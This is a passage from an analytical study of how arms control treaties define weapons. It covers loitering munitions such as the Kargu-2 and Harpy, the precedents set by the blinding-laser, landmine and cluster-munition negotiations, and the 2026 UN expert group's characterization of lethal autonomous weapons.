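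The table applies each agreement's definitions to four weapons, regardless of which governments had joined.

| Weapon | Does it select its own targets? | INF Treaty | Missile Technology Control Regime | UN Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper | No, an operator does | Disputed | Strictest category as written | Combat aircraft |
| Shahed-136, basic version | No, it flies to set coordinates | Banned | Looser category | Missile |
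| Harpy | Yes | Banned if its range reached 500 km | Looser category | Missile |
| Kargu-2 | Disputed | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |

The table's other columns do not match the answers in the second. The Shahed and the Harpy fall into the same categories, although only the Harpy selects targets. This is not a fault in the agreements, since none of them was meant to regulate autonomy, but it shows why a rule on autonomy should not be based on the type of vehicle.

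The thresholds have also become less useful for their original purposes. Engineers have made warheads and sensors smaller, so a weapon can now do serious damage with a load far below 500 kilograms. Range is less informative too, because manufacturers now launch loitering munitions from other aircraft. The American company Kratos tested a Switchblade launch from one of its drones and said this increased the munition's useful range "by orders of magnitude", although the munition's own range stayed the same.

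### What happened with Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya submitted a report of more than 500 pages. In one paragraph, the panel said that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down General Khalifa Haftar's retreating forces the previous year. It said that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator and had "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". News organisations reported this as the first time an autonomous weapon had hunted people.

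The Kargu-2 weighs about seven kilograms and can fly for 30 minutes. The panel described it as part of the fighting in Libya and as able to attack without a data link to its operator. As Bode and Watts point out, the panel did not say whether anyone had used the Kargu-2 in an autonomous mode there, or whether it had killed or injured anyone. The panel's paragraph also mentions ordinary armed drones and "other loitering munitions", so it isn't clear which weapon carried out which attack.

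The missing data link does not settle whether Kargu-2 chose its own targets. STM, the manufacturer, said in a 2018 promotional video that the drone could "autonomously fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates". A drone that flies to coordinates needs no link, but a person has chosen its target. The panel's word "find" suggests that the weapon searched for targets, though the panel did not explain how it knew this.

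STM denied that Kargu-2 had made autonomous attacks in Libya. Before the UN report, it had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". Afterwards, it said that an operator carries out every strike and that autonomy is only for navigation. It also dropped the word "autonomous" from its descriptions of the drone. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed its language rather than the weapon. The timing supports this, but the original advertising may also have exaggerated what Kargu-2 could do.

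Sari instead doubts the case because the panel's account does not show that Kargu-2 developed and legally validated its own targets. That is true, but the Harpy doesn't do this either, and Sari counts it as autonomous. To count as autonomous by the same standard, Kargu-2 would only need to match objects against a stored profile and attack them without approval. It may have done this in Libya, but the evidence doesn't prove it.

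### What Bode and Watts found in 24 weapons

Bode and Watts looked for signs of autonomy in 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 countries had acquired. They published the details separately in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023). All 24 appeared to have some automated navigation, and manufacturers or analysts described at least eight as having software that recognises targets or objects.

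Most manufacturers said a person had to approve each attack, and most of the weapons had a way to call one off. But Bode and Watts concluded that the weapons they examined seemed to have a "latent capability" to select and strike targets without approval. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* similarly states that attacks are usually approved but that the weapons appear able to use force without an operator's approval.

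The evidence for this is mostly brochures, press reports and interviews, as Bode and Watts acknowledge. Manufacturers use "autonomous" loosely. The Polish Warmate, for example, has a "fully autonomous attack mode" that only homes in on targets the operator has already selected. The finding is strongest for weapons with target recognition and weakest for those that only navigate and track, so "latent capability" probably overstates what some of the 24 weapons can do.

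The evidence on what the weapons attack is firmer. Early models attacked radars, but 14 of the 24 can carry a fragmentation warhead meant for use against people. Manufacturers also promote several for fighting in cities. If an army let one of these weapons attack without human approval, the target profile would have to describe a person or an ordinary-looking vehicle, which is much harder to describe accurately than a radar signal.

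Bode and Watts compare the uncertainty about where a loitering munition will strike to the wide-area effects of other explosive weapons. Supporters answer that a weapon that can observe an area before striking may distinguish civilians from fighters better than a mortar can. That is a good argument for a Harop with an attentive operator, but not for a weapon that attacks whatever matches its target profile. In a post on the ICRC's blog, Bode and Watts (2023) called for binding rules and extended their argument about precedents from air defence to loitering munitions.

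### Drones that finish the attack alone

The war in Ukraine has since given armies a strong reason to automate the last part of an attack, because jamming often cuts the link between a pilot and a small drone just before it hits. Developers responded with software that lets the pilot mark a vehicle on the screen. The drone then follows the vehicle and dives at it, even if the pilot loses the video feed.

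Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance of this kind raised the success rate of attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At those rates, hitting 100 targets takes 125 to 143 drones instead of 500 to 1,000. In July 2025 the software company Auterion announced it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract.

These drones finish attacks alone, but a person has picked the specific target, so they resemble a homing missile more than a Harpy. Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025 was similar. Ukraine's security service said that some drones that lost their signal continued along a planned route using artificial intelligence. The planners had already chosen the airfields and the types of aircraft to hit, though public accounts do not establish how far each drone's software chose between the parked bombers.

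Russia's V2U drone may go further. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that the drone searches for and selects targets by itself, using a commercially available Nvidia computer. Wreckage can show that a drone had a camera and enough computing power to do this, but it is weaker evidence of what the software did in a particular attack. The account also comes from Russia's opponent in the war.

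*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group ARI, agrees with Crootof that such weapons are already in service and counts Harpy-class munitions among them. It is right about the Harpy, but most of the drones in Ukraine are harder to classify because the difference between them and the Harpy may be a software setting.

### When approval is a software setting

The Israeli SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that recognises targets from images. A pilot normally assigns a target to each bomb. According to its maker, the customer's policy and rules of engagement determine whether the bomb may attack something else if it can't find that target. Two air forces could therefore own the same bomb, but only one might allow it to switch targets. The maker has also suggested that it might later add automatic selection of a second target.

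Crootof classifies a weapon by what it can do, even if its operators never use its autonomous mode. She compares such a weapon to a robot vacuum cleaner that can either clean one spot or find its own way around a room. The vacuum cleaner is still an autonomous robot, she argues, even if its owner only ever uses it on one spot. She applies the same reasoning to South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun, which normally relies on input from a human supervisor but reportedly has a mode that doesn't.

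Defining a weapon by what it can do avoids having to prove which mode a soldier used, but someone must decide what counts as a capability. A setting in a menu surely counts. It is less clear whether a feature counts if the manufacturer could add it by an update, or if a competent engineer could write it in a few weeks. An official at AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, said that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". On the widest reading, almost any armed drone with a camera and a decent computer would be an autonomous weapon, and few governments would accept that definition.

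A test based on how a weapon was used is hard to verify, because a loitering munition usually destroys itself along with any record on board, and the army that launched it keeps whatever records remain. If investigators find no sign of a radio link, the munition may have attacked autonomously, flown to preset coordinates, or lost its link to enemy jamming.

Inspections would not help much either. As with Spider, inspectors may learn little about a weapon's mode from its hardware. Governments are unlikely to show their code to rivals, and an army could change the setting on every weapon it owns after the inspectors leave.

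A more practical approach may be to regulate what the weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. It can abandon the attack, continue towards the target the operator marked, or look for a new one. Only a weapon that looks for a new one has started to select targets. A government can test this before it buys the weapon. ARI wants certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, so that the military and Congress can review these design choices. Certification would help a government control its own forces, but other countries would still have to trust what it says about its weapons.

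Even with approval switched on, the operator may have little time to think. The maker of the Warmate says one person can control ten at once, and STM has described swarms of up to 20 Kargu-2 drones. If ten Warmates each found a target within the same minute, the operator would have an average of six seconds for each decision. Crootof argues that a weapon is effectively autonomous unless the operator has enough time to assess the target, its military importance and the likely harm to others. By that standard, whether a Warmate is autonomous could depend on how many others its operator is controlling.

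Bode and Watts also recommend limits on how long such weapons may operate and over what area. Flight time is easier to verify than software because it depends on a fuel tank or battery that an inspector can measure. The search area is usually a software setting, so it is harder to verify.

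## Why negotiators chose these lines, and how well the lines held

Governments have agreed on limits for mines and cluster munitions but on hardly any for loitering munitions. People who study such negotiations usually point to some mix of five explanations: how much harm to civilians was on record, how badly armies wanted the weapon, how simple the rule was, whether one state could block it, and which side had to prove its case. Two other negotiations help test these explanations. In 1995 governments banned a laser weapon that had hurt hardly anyone, and in 2011 a separate negotiation on limits for cluster munitions failed, although these weapons had killed or injured thousands.

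### Lasers built to blind

Armies use lasers to measure distances and to mark targets for guided bombs, and a strong enough beam can also destroy an eye. Sweden proposed a ban on blinding lasers in the talks that produced the CCW in 1980. According to Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, other governments rejected it. They disagreed about whether blinding counts as unnecessary suffering, which the law of war forbids armies to inflict even on soldiers, and they feared for their range finders. (Sean Watts is a law professor and US Army Reserve lawyer, and not the Watts who studied loitering munitions with Bode.)

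The ICRC held four meetings of experts on blinding laser weapons between 1989 and 1991. According to the medical evidence, a laser can turn the water in the eye's tissue to steam, and no treatment repairs the damage. The United States resisted a ban until 1995, then changed its policy shortly before a CCW review conference. It had at least ten laser weapons in development at the time, but Watts thinks they were mainly for disabling optical sensors.

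In October 1995 the conference adopted Protocol IV to the CCW, which bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether blinding is their "sole combat function" or "one of their combat functions". A maker therefore can't escape the ban by giving the laser a second purpose. Less than seven months later, the same conference adopted the looser "primarily designed" test for anti-personnel mines in Amended Protocol II. Both decisions required consensus, so the wording for lasers was probably stricter because armies expected to lose little by giving up blinding lasers.

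Armies also kept the lasers they cared about. France and Germany wanted to outlaw blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the laser's design, but the United States and the United Kingdom got their way, and the ban covers only weapons built to blind. The protocol doesn't cover blinding that happens as a side effect of legitimate laser use, including attacks on optical equipment. It also protects only "unenhanced vision", so on a literal reading it allows a laser built to blind soldiers who are looking through binoculars.

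Watts counted 104 parties to the protocol on blinding lasers in 2015 and calls it a rare case of states banning a weapon before anyone deployed it. Watts adds that blinding lasers offered armies little, since other direct-fire weapons could already reach the same targets. The protocol shows that governments can ban a weapon early, but it is weak evidence that they would do so with one they expect to need.

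### The cluster munitions protocol that failed

The United States, Russia and China did not join the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, and CCW members kept discussing a weaker agreement that those three might accept. A review conference in Geneva considered the last draft in November 2011. It would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. Governments could have kept newer ones that had a safeguard such as a self-destruct mechanism, or that failed no more than 1% of the time, and would have had up to 12 years to give up the other newer ones. The draft would presumably have allowed the M85, which had performed so badly in Lebanon.

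The United States argued that the draft would bind the countries that held most of the world's stocks. It said the ban would immediately cover more than two million of its own cluster munitions, with over 100 million submunitions. This was a serious argument, because that is more than half the number of submunitions that members of the 2008 convention had destroyed by 2025. According to Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), they had destroyed nearly 1.5 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions. But the draft ban covered munitions from before 1980, which armies were most likely to scrap anyway.

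In 2011, about fifty states said they could not accept the draft protocol. Critics, including the ICRC, objected that governments had never before followed a strong humanitarian rule with a weaker one on the same subject, and that the protocol would make the newer munitions look acceptable. The conference required consensus, so supporters of a strict ban were able to block the weaker one, and it ended without an agreement. Campaigners usually complain that consensus protects the big military powers.

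### Seven negotiations compared

| Negotiation | Harm on record | Could armies spare the weapon? | Rule | Could one state block? | Who had to prove their case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting naval mines, 1907 | Yes | Partly | Simple | No | Those who wanted limits | Time limit |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Almost none | Yes | Simple | Yes | Those who wanted a ban | Ban |
| Landmines in the CCW, 1996 | Extensive | Partly | Complicated | Yes | Those who wanted limits | Restrictions |
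| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Extensive | Disputed | Simple | No | Those who wanted exceptions | Ban |
| Vehicle mines, 2006 | Poor data | No | Complicated | Yes | Those who wanted limits | No agreement |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Extensive | Partly | Simple ban, complicated exemption | No | Those who wanted exemptions | Ban |
| Cluster munitions in the CCW, 2011 | Extensive | Only the oldest | Complicated | Yes | Disputed | No agreement |

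None of the five explanations predicts the result by itself. Evidence of harm is a poor predictor. Governments banned blinding lasers with almost no victims on record. In 2011 they failed to agree on a cluster munitions protocol, although they knew at least as much about the harm as they had in 2008, when many of them agreed to a ban.

Evidence of harm seems to matter more for putting a weapon on the agenda and for deciding exactly where the line falls. Without the study of duds in Lebanon, for example, the 2008 convention might well have exempted the M85. In the talks on vehicle mines, by contrast, there were few reliable casualty figures, so opponents of new rules could say the problem was small.

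The two cluster munition negotiations come close to a natural experiment, because they dealt with the same weapon only three years apart. The comparison is imperfect because the governments that most wanted a ban already had one by 2011, so they had little to gain from a weaker text.

### What armies could spare

Watts thinks a weapon's effectiveness is probably the most important influence on whether states will regulate it. States have rarely given up weapons that can reach enemies other weapons can't, such as flamethrowers, or that might win a war outright, such as nuclear bombs. Watts names five other influences: how new the weapon is, how widely armies have deployed it, whether doctors can treat its wounds, whether it threatens to upset the existing military order, and how notorious it is with the public.

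Mines and cluster munitions fit this theory badly, because both weapons were effective and armies had huge numbers of them. Watts attributes their bans to long campaigns that made the weapons notorious. Watts also concedes that politics, timing and personalities may outweigh any trait of the weapon, and that states can refuse to ban a weapon but accept limits on its use. With these concessions, the theory can fit almost any outcome.

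Claims about military value can also be circular, since people tend to call a weapon dispensable once armies have given it up. The weapons that armies kept are better evidence. In 1997 governments kept command-detonated charges and vehicle mines. In 2008 France and Norway gave up older cluster munitions but kept BONUS. The lasers protocol allowed range finders. Each treaty banned roughly what the participating armies could replace, which supports the military explanation better than any general claim that the banned weapons were useless.

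A weapon's military value also depends on who owns it and which countries are nearby. The United States wanted to keep its mines in South Korea because of the threat from North Korea. Finland joined the Ottawa Convention only in 2012, later than almost all of western Europe, and left when it felt more threatened by Russia.

*Autonomous weapons* (Watts, 2016) applied the theory to weapons that select their own targets. It found signs of both tolerance and resistance, but concluded that resistance prevailed, especially because of uncertainty about how effective the weapons would be. Bondar's hit rates for self-guiding drones suggest that the war in Ukraine has reduced that uncertainty, although a person still picks those drones' targets. Under Watts's theory, such results should make a ban harder to achieve, but limits on use might remain possible.

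### Whether simple rules do better

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth compared successful and failed attempts at arms control. They concluded that success depends on whether a limit is feasible and whether states want it, which they decide by weighing the weapon's military value against how horrible it seems. Scharre had argued in *Army of None* that clear rules work best, because "no gas" is much easier to understand and follow than a rule that sometimes permits gas. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) cites Scharre, Watts and Crootof for a similar view.

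The Ottawa Convention supports this argument, because it makes no exception for fenced minefields, mines with self-destruct timers, or any other "smart" mine. The Convention on Cluster Munitions supports it less well. Its exemption for sensor-fuzed weapons has five technical conditions, yet members have kept to the treaty. Perhaps soldiers and the public need to understand only the ban, while the details of the exemption matter mainly to ministries and manufacturers. Simple wording can also hide an unsettled question, as the long dispute over which mines count as "designed" for vehicles shows.

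A simple rule probably helps more after a treaty takes effect than during the negotiations. If someone finds a new pressure-plate mine that a member of the Ottawa Convention has laid against enemy soldiers, the breach is obvious. To identify a breach of Amended Protocol II, the same person would need to know whether the mine had a timer, how long ago soldiers laid it, and whether they had fenced the area.

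### Voting rules and the burden of proof

The conferences that adopted the 1997 landmine ban and the 2008 cluster munitions ban could decide by a two-thirds majority, whereas the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) requires consensus. Campaigners for each ban left the CCW after one failed attempt there. *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'*, in World Politics Review, points out that the campaign against autonomous weapons stayed for two conference cycles over ten years.

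Borrie's history of the Oslo process puts more weight on the burden of proof, which fell on the governments that wanted to keep a cluster munition. Borrie followed the process closely as a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute. The blank spaces in the Vienna draft and MacKay's questions in Dublin support his reading. But a history of one negotiation can't establish that the same method would work elsewhere.

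The voting rule also affects who bears the burden of proof. In the CCW, existing law stays unless every state agrees to change it, so anyone who wants a limit has to convince every state. In Dublin, the draft already banned cluster munitions in general, and 107 governments took part. If all of them had voted, a two-thirds majority would have required 72. The roughly 15 governments that had hoped to keep some types were far short of that and had to persuade others, which is why a study of duds could do so much damage to their case. In a consensus forum, the United Kingdom could have disputed the study and blocked the text.

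Under majority voting, states that expect to lose can stay away. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the *Yale Law Journal*, draws on Amended Protocol II to argue that regulation is more likely than a ban to get the United States, China and Russia to comply. All three joined the Protocol, but Russia, a party since 2005, has still laid mines across Ukraine on a vast scale. Some of those mines may have met the Protocol's conditions, but Russia's membership did little to limit the harm.

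A ban can also influence states that never join it. The United States adopted much of the Ottawa Convention as national policy in 2014 and again in 2022. Cluster Munition Monitor noted that Israel and Cambodia, which have not joined the 2008 convention, had protested when others allegedly used cluster munitions against them.

### Borrowing from the landmine campaign

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have modelled much of their strategy on these earlier successes. In *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), Human Rights Watch searched existing treaties for models and argued that governments had already accepted similar provisions, including a ban on a weapon before armies had used it widely. The study makes a good case that lawyers could draft a treaty on autonomous weapons. It is less useful for predicting whether military powers would want one, because its best example of early action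 is the ban on blinding lasers, which few armies minded giving up.

Several of the landmine campaign's methods work poorly against autonomous weapons. Doctors could count mine amputees and photographers could photograph them, but autonomous weapons don't cause a distinctive wound, and investigators often can't tell from the wreckage whether a person chose the target. Campaigners also argued that mines can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, but this argument may become weaker for autonomous weapons as sensors improve. The phrase "killer robots" attracts attention but makes the problem sound remote. Campaigners against blinding lasers had the same trouble in the 1980s, when many governments thought such weapons were science fiction.

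Some scholars therefore advise campaigners to argue from human dignity, an objection that better sensors would not resolve. They also advise asking for a duty to keep people in control instead of a ban on a category of weapon. They reason that autonomy is a function engineers can add to almost any weapon, whereas a mine is a recognisable object.

That contrast is a little too sharp. Victim activation is also a function, which a soldier can add to a Claymore with a tripwire fuze, and the Ottawa Convention still bans it. Autonomy is harder to ban because software is hard to inspect. A duty of human control would not remove this difficulty, and it would also need a standard for the operator's judgement, which the Ottawa Convention lacks.

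### How members have behaved

Members have complied well with the cluster munitions ban. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any member since governments adopted the text in May 2008. UN News (2025) reported that ten countries, none of them members, had used the weapons in the convention's first 15 years, and that 18 countries had stopped making them. According to Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), 42 members have destroyed all the stocks they declared. An official paper for the September 2026 review conference, Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026), says that 18 of the 28 states that reported contamination have declared clearance complete.

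This success is partly due to selection, because governments that expected to need cluster munitions mostly didn't join. Few members have had to fight off an invasion since joining. In one unresolved case, somebody used cluster munitions in the north of Mali, a member state, in May 2026, but Human Rights Watch says nobody could confirm who.

Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, none of which belong to the treaty, all used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026. The weapons killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, and 87% of those whose status is known were civilians. Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026) divides the total into 946 casualties from attacks and 117 from unexploded remnants, or duds. Ukraine alone had 927 casualties. In a year of heavy fighting, explosions over a wide area therefore caused far more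 of the recorded casualties than duds did, though the duds will go on hurting people for decades.

The figures for mines are worse. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, about 84% of them civilians. That is about 10% more than the 2024 total of 6,279 reported by UN News (2025).

These totals are a poor measure of the Ottawa Convention's effect because they include vehicle mines, unexploded shells and other remnants. In 2024, manufactured anti-personnel mines caused 1,540 of the casualties and improvised mines set off by their victims caused 2,077, according to MAG's *2025 Landmine Monitor out now* (2025). Half of the 2025 casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the convention. Syria's total rose by more than 50% to 1,602 as people went home after the Assad government fell.

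Members' conduct is a better test, and their record is good, though not as good as for cluster munitions. Landmine Monitor's *Civilian Landmine Casualties Escalate* (2025) reports that 31 members have finished clearing their land since 1999. Clearance teams destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). But Landmine Monitor found that Ukraine, a member, had used anti-personnel mines. It also found signs of new use along the border between Thailand and Cambodia, both members, but did not confirm who was responsible.

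### Five states leave, and Ukraine tries to pause

Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 and became the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025. It had never owned cluster munitions, but its government argued that a small country facing Russia should not rule out a weapon that Russia uses freely. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined the convention.

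Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa Convention on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls these five withdrawals the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. The governments cited Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the "security situation in our region", as quoted by ABC News.

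The convention had 166 members in 2025. Five have left and Lebanon has joined, so it now has 162. The five that left include most of the European members that border Russia.

Ukraine could not leave as easily, because it was at war. Withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention normally takes effect six months after notice, but under Article 20 a state that is in an armed conflict at that point remains bound until the conflict ends. The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) says that Ukraine announced its withdrawal on 29 June 2025. In July, however, it notified the United Nations of a suspension for the length of the war. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) calls the suspension unlawful because the treaty's prohibitions also apply in war, and reports that several states have formally objected. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report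 reveals worst ever violations* (2025) describes both the suspension and Ukraine's use of mines as grave breaches.

### The case for leaving and the reply

The security case for leaving the Ottawa Convention is that Russia never joined and uses mines on a huge scale, so the treaty restrains only its neighbours. Those neighbours have small armies, and Finland's land border with Russia is about 1,340 kilometres long. Mines can slow an attacker where there are too few soldiers to hold the line, and Russia's minefields slowed Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023. Military analysts told The Star that leaving the convention could help Ukraine slow Russian advances. Governments also hope that the possibility of minefields will deter an attack, in which case they might never need to lay the mines.

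Humanitarian campaigners reply that countries will be laying these mines on their own land. Mark Hiznay of Landmine Monitor warns in Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense* that clearing the land and helping new victims can take decades and enormous resources. Recent casualties in Syria show what can happen when families return to mined land. At least 80,000 people across Europe signed a petition against the withdrawals. Campaigners also fear that a ban will not mean much if governments drop it as soon as they feel threatened, since almost every state that lays mines feels threatened.

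The case for leaving the convention is strongest for fenced and recorded minefields behind a fortified border, where few civilians go. It is weaker for mines that soldiers scatter during a retreat, which is when an outnumbered army may want them most. The case also depends on how much anti-personnel mines add to the weapons the convention already allows, such as vehicle mines, charges fired by an operator, and drones. Finland had bought several of these as replacements and still decided to leave. Norway, which also borders Russia but for only about 200 kilometres, has stayed. Both governments are well informed, so their disagreement suggests that the mines' military advantage is real but not overwhelming.

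### Whether the wording failed

A state that wants a banned weapon can try to reinterpret the treaty, break it or leave. The five states left, even though doing so hurt their reputations somewhat, which suggests that they saw no plausible way to argue that the definition excluded new victim-activated mines. Ukraine likewise didn't argue that its mines fell outside Article 2, so the core of the definition survived the change in politics in both cases.

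The evidence is less favourable at the edges of the definition. Governments that wanted vehicle mines with sensitive fuzes stayed in the convention and argued that it allowed these mines. Governments have little reason to leave a treaty over a weapon that its wording may already permit, so a lack of withdrawals can mean that a definition is easy to accept because it is loose. The same caution applies to the lasers protocol, which has held partly because armies kept every laser they wanted.

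All five states still belong to Amended Protocol II, so its rules on fences and timers apply to any anti-personnel mine their soldiers lay by hand. The legal limit now depends on how long a mine stays dangerous and who can reach it, and no longer on who sets it off.

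## What the draft definition of autonomous weapons takes from the older treaties

Governments have no treaty on autonomous weapons, but the GGE adopted a shared description of them by consensus on 4 September 2026, in paragraph 25 of the report on its last three years of work. According to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries agreed to the text. They included the United States, Russia and China, none of which had joined the Ottawa Convention or the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

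The group calls the description of "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS) a characterization, and it is not binding. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that they were working on elements of a possible instrument, not a binding text. That probably made agreement easier, since a government could accept a broad description without giving up any weapon.

### Paragraph 25, phrase by phrase

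Under the draft definition, a system counts as an autonomous weapon if its parts, working together, can find, choose and lethally attack a target without any action by its operator. Several of the definition's phrases date from the last week of talks.

The description in paragraph 25 begins with "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The older treaties instead define single objects, such as a mine, a bomb or a laser. Paragraph 25 would cover a field of sensors whose computer calls in artillery, because the sensors, the computer and the guns operate together. The Ottawa Convention does not cover such a system.

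The June draft had required the components to be "functionally integrated". At the talks on 31 August, the US delegate said that the term "really doesn't work for us", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The United States wanted to make clear that the system as a whole, not each component, performs the targeting functions.

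Sari discusses the new wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Under the June wording, a component counted as part of the system only if the weapon needed it to work. A missile launcher would count, but a weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not, because the battery can fire without it. The chair told delegations that the new wording meant the same, but Sari doubts this. In a network, different sensors may find the target in different attacks, so it isn't always possible to say in advance what the system consists of.

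The words "capable of" make the definition depend on what a weapon can do, so Phalanx counts even when its crew leaves it in manual mode. They don't settle whether a function already counts if it needs only a software update, a question that loitering munitions raise.

Sari also warns in EJIL: Talk! that, read literally, the description might cover a surveillance system just because it could contribute to an autonomous attack. That reading seems strained, because the capability belongs to the combination, not to each part. Even so, Additional Protocol I obliges its members to review the legality of new weapons, and they would need to know whether a surveillance network is part of one.

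The definition next lists three functions, "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". South Africa proposed "positively identify", to add certainty and reliability. Adding "positively" would probably have done harm, because a weapon that identified its targets badly would have fallen outside the definition and escaped any rules attached to it. A quality requirement works better as a rule than as part of a definition, and the adopted sentence leaves the word out.

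The United States had long wanted the text to mention lethality, but the June draft did not. France objected to defining lethality because humanitarian law has no such concept, and France read the draft as covering weapons that injure people or destroy objects as well as weapons that kill. The adopted text covers only systems that can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". This is narrower than the Ottawa Convention, which also covers mines that only injure or incapacitate.

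The phrase excludes less than it seems to, again because of the words "capable of". Phalanx usually shoots at missiles with nobody on board, but it can also shoot at a crewed aircraft. A gun designed so that it could not fire at anything larger than a small drone might fall outside the definition, which would come close to exempting automatic fire at objects with nobody on board. Governments could still argue about deaths from stray rounds or falling debris.

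The last condition is that the system can do all this "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A weapon still fits the description if a supervisor can stop an attack, because it can finish the attack if the supervisor does nothing. A weapon that needs an operator to press a button for each shot falls outside it. The sentence sets no standard for how carefully that operator must look before pressing, as with command-detonated charges under the Ottawa Convention.

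### From "or" to "and"

The list of functions goes back to the ICRC, which in 2014 introduced the idea of "critical functions". Modern weapons automate many tasks, including navigation and self-diagnosis, and the ICRC wanted to single out the tasks that raise legal and ethical concerns. The GGE's first agreed conclusion on the subject, in 2019, referred to autonomy in the "identification, selection or engagement" of a target.

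Much of the later argument was about the word "or". A person or a machine can perform each of the three functions, so there are eight ways to divide the work. The successive texts, which Sari traces in detail, cover very different numbers of them.

| Text | What the machine must do alone | Divisions of work covered, out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 conclusion | Identify, select or engage | 7 |
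| November 2024 draft | Identify and/or select, and engage | 3 |
| May 2025 draft | Select and engage | 2, or 1 if selecting includes identifying |
| December 2025 draft | Identify, select and engage | 1 |
| September 2026 report | Identify, select and engage | 1 |

If the definition joins the three tasks with "or", a weapon counts as autonomous when the machine does any one of them. That would include most homing missiles and a drone that dives on a vehicle its pilot has marked. If it joins them with "and", the machine has to do all three. An August 2024 draft used "and" but also covered systems that merely support the three tasks, which might have included software that recommends targets to a headquarters. The chair had removed the wording about support by November.

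According to the chair's record of the first 2025 session, which Sari quotes, some delegations wanted a broad text without loopholes, while others feared regulating weapons that armies already use lawfully. Supporters of "and" cited the 2019 conclusion as their authority, although it says "or". Draft articles from a group of states in 2023 used "and" in the preamble and "or" in the second article.

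The main objection to "and" in the definition is that a maker can keep a system outside it by handing just one function back to a person. Suppose software finds targets, ranks them and aims the weapon, and an operator approves every proposal within a second. If selection means giving final approval, the operator has selected the target, and the system does not count as autonomous.

Sari accepts that this is a problem but would not go back to "or". If people did all of the identifying or all of the selecting, they would in effect be choosing the target, and the machine would only carry out the attack. Sari prefers the May 2025 formula, "select and engage", where selection includes identification and every other step that narrows down the candidates. The question would then be which steps people perform before activation and which the machine performs. This describes real weapons better, but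 it would not end the argument, because governments would still have to decide how much of the selection a person must do.

The same formula explains why the definition omitted "identify" for a few months. The chair dropped the word in May 2025, reasoning that a system has to identify a target before selecting it. Many delegations liked the shorter text, but others said that identification and selection are separate stages of targeting, and worried that the text might now cover weapons the group had not meant to discuss. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists two revisions of the definition and a background paper by the chair on three successive days that September.

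The ICRC proposed restoring "identify" to the draft definition, although in 2015 it had treated identification as part of selection. It defined the word to mean that the system scans its surroundings and matches a person or object against a target profile set in advance. By December the draft included the word again, but without the ICRC's definition. The omission matters most for mines, because a tripwire does not scan or match anything, while some newer mines do.

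### When the user has already picked the target

People always do some of the selecting, if only by writing the target profile. In December 2025 the chair added a sentence to stop makers from using this to claim that their weapons fall outside the definition. It said that a system can still be a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets.

A second sentence, first proposed in March 2026, narrowed the definition instead. In its June form, it excluded a system if the people behind an attack, from its planners to the crew, had themselves chosen "the specific target or group of targets". This exclusion closely resembles the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons.

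On 31 August the chair suggested repeating the word "specific" before "group of targets". The United States thought this redundant but was willing to accept it. Turkey would discuss changes to the paragraph only if the exclusion of weapons whose users choose the target remained in full. Italy and France also supported excluding these weapons.

The exclusion was still in the draft when the final week began. But later that month Austria told a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the final text had lost important paragraphs, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The June wording is therefore more reliable evidence of what many governments intended than of what they adopted.

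The exclusion fits badly with the rest of the paragraph. The main sentence depends on what a system can do, which an official can establish for a weapon in storage, but the exclusion depends on what people do in a particular attack. If Britain's Brimstone missile can work both ways, it could fall outside the description when a crew fires it at one tank and inside when the crew lets it search for any tank. That may be acceptable for a rule on using weapons, but a rule on producing or stockpiling them would need a different test, because nobody has determined a target for a stored missile.

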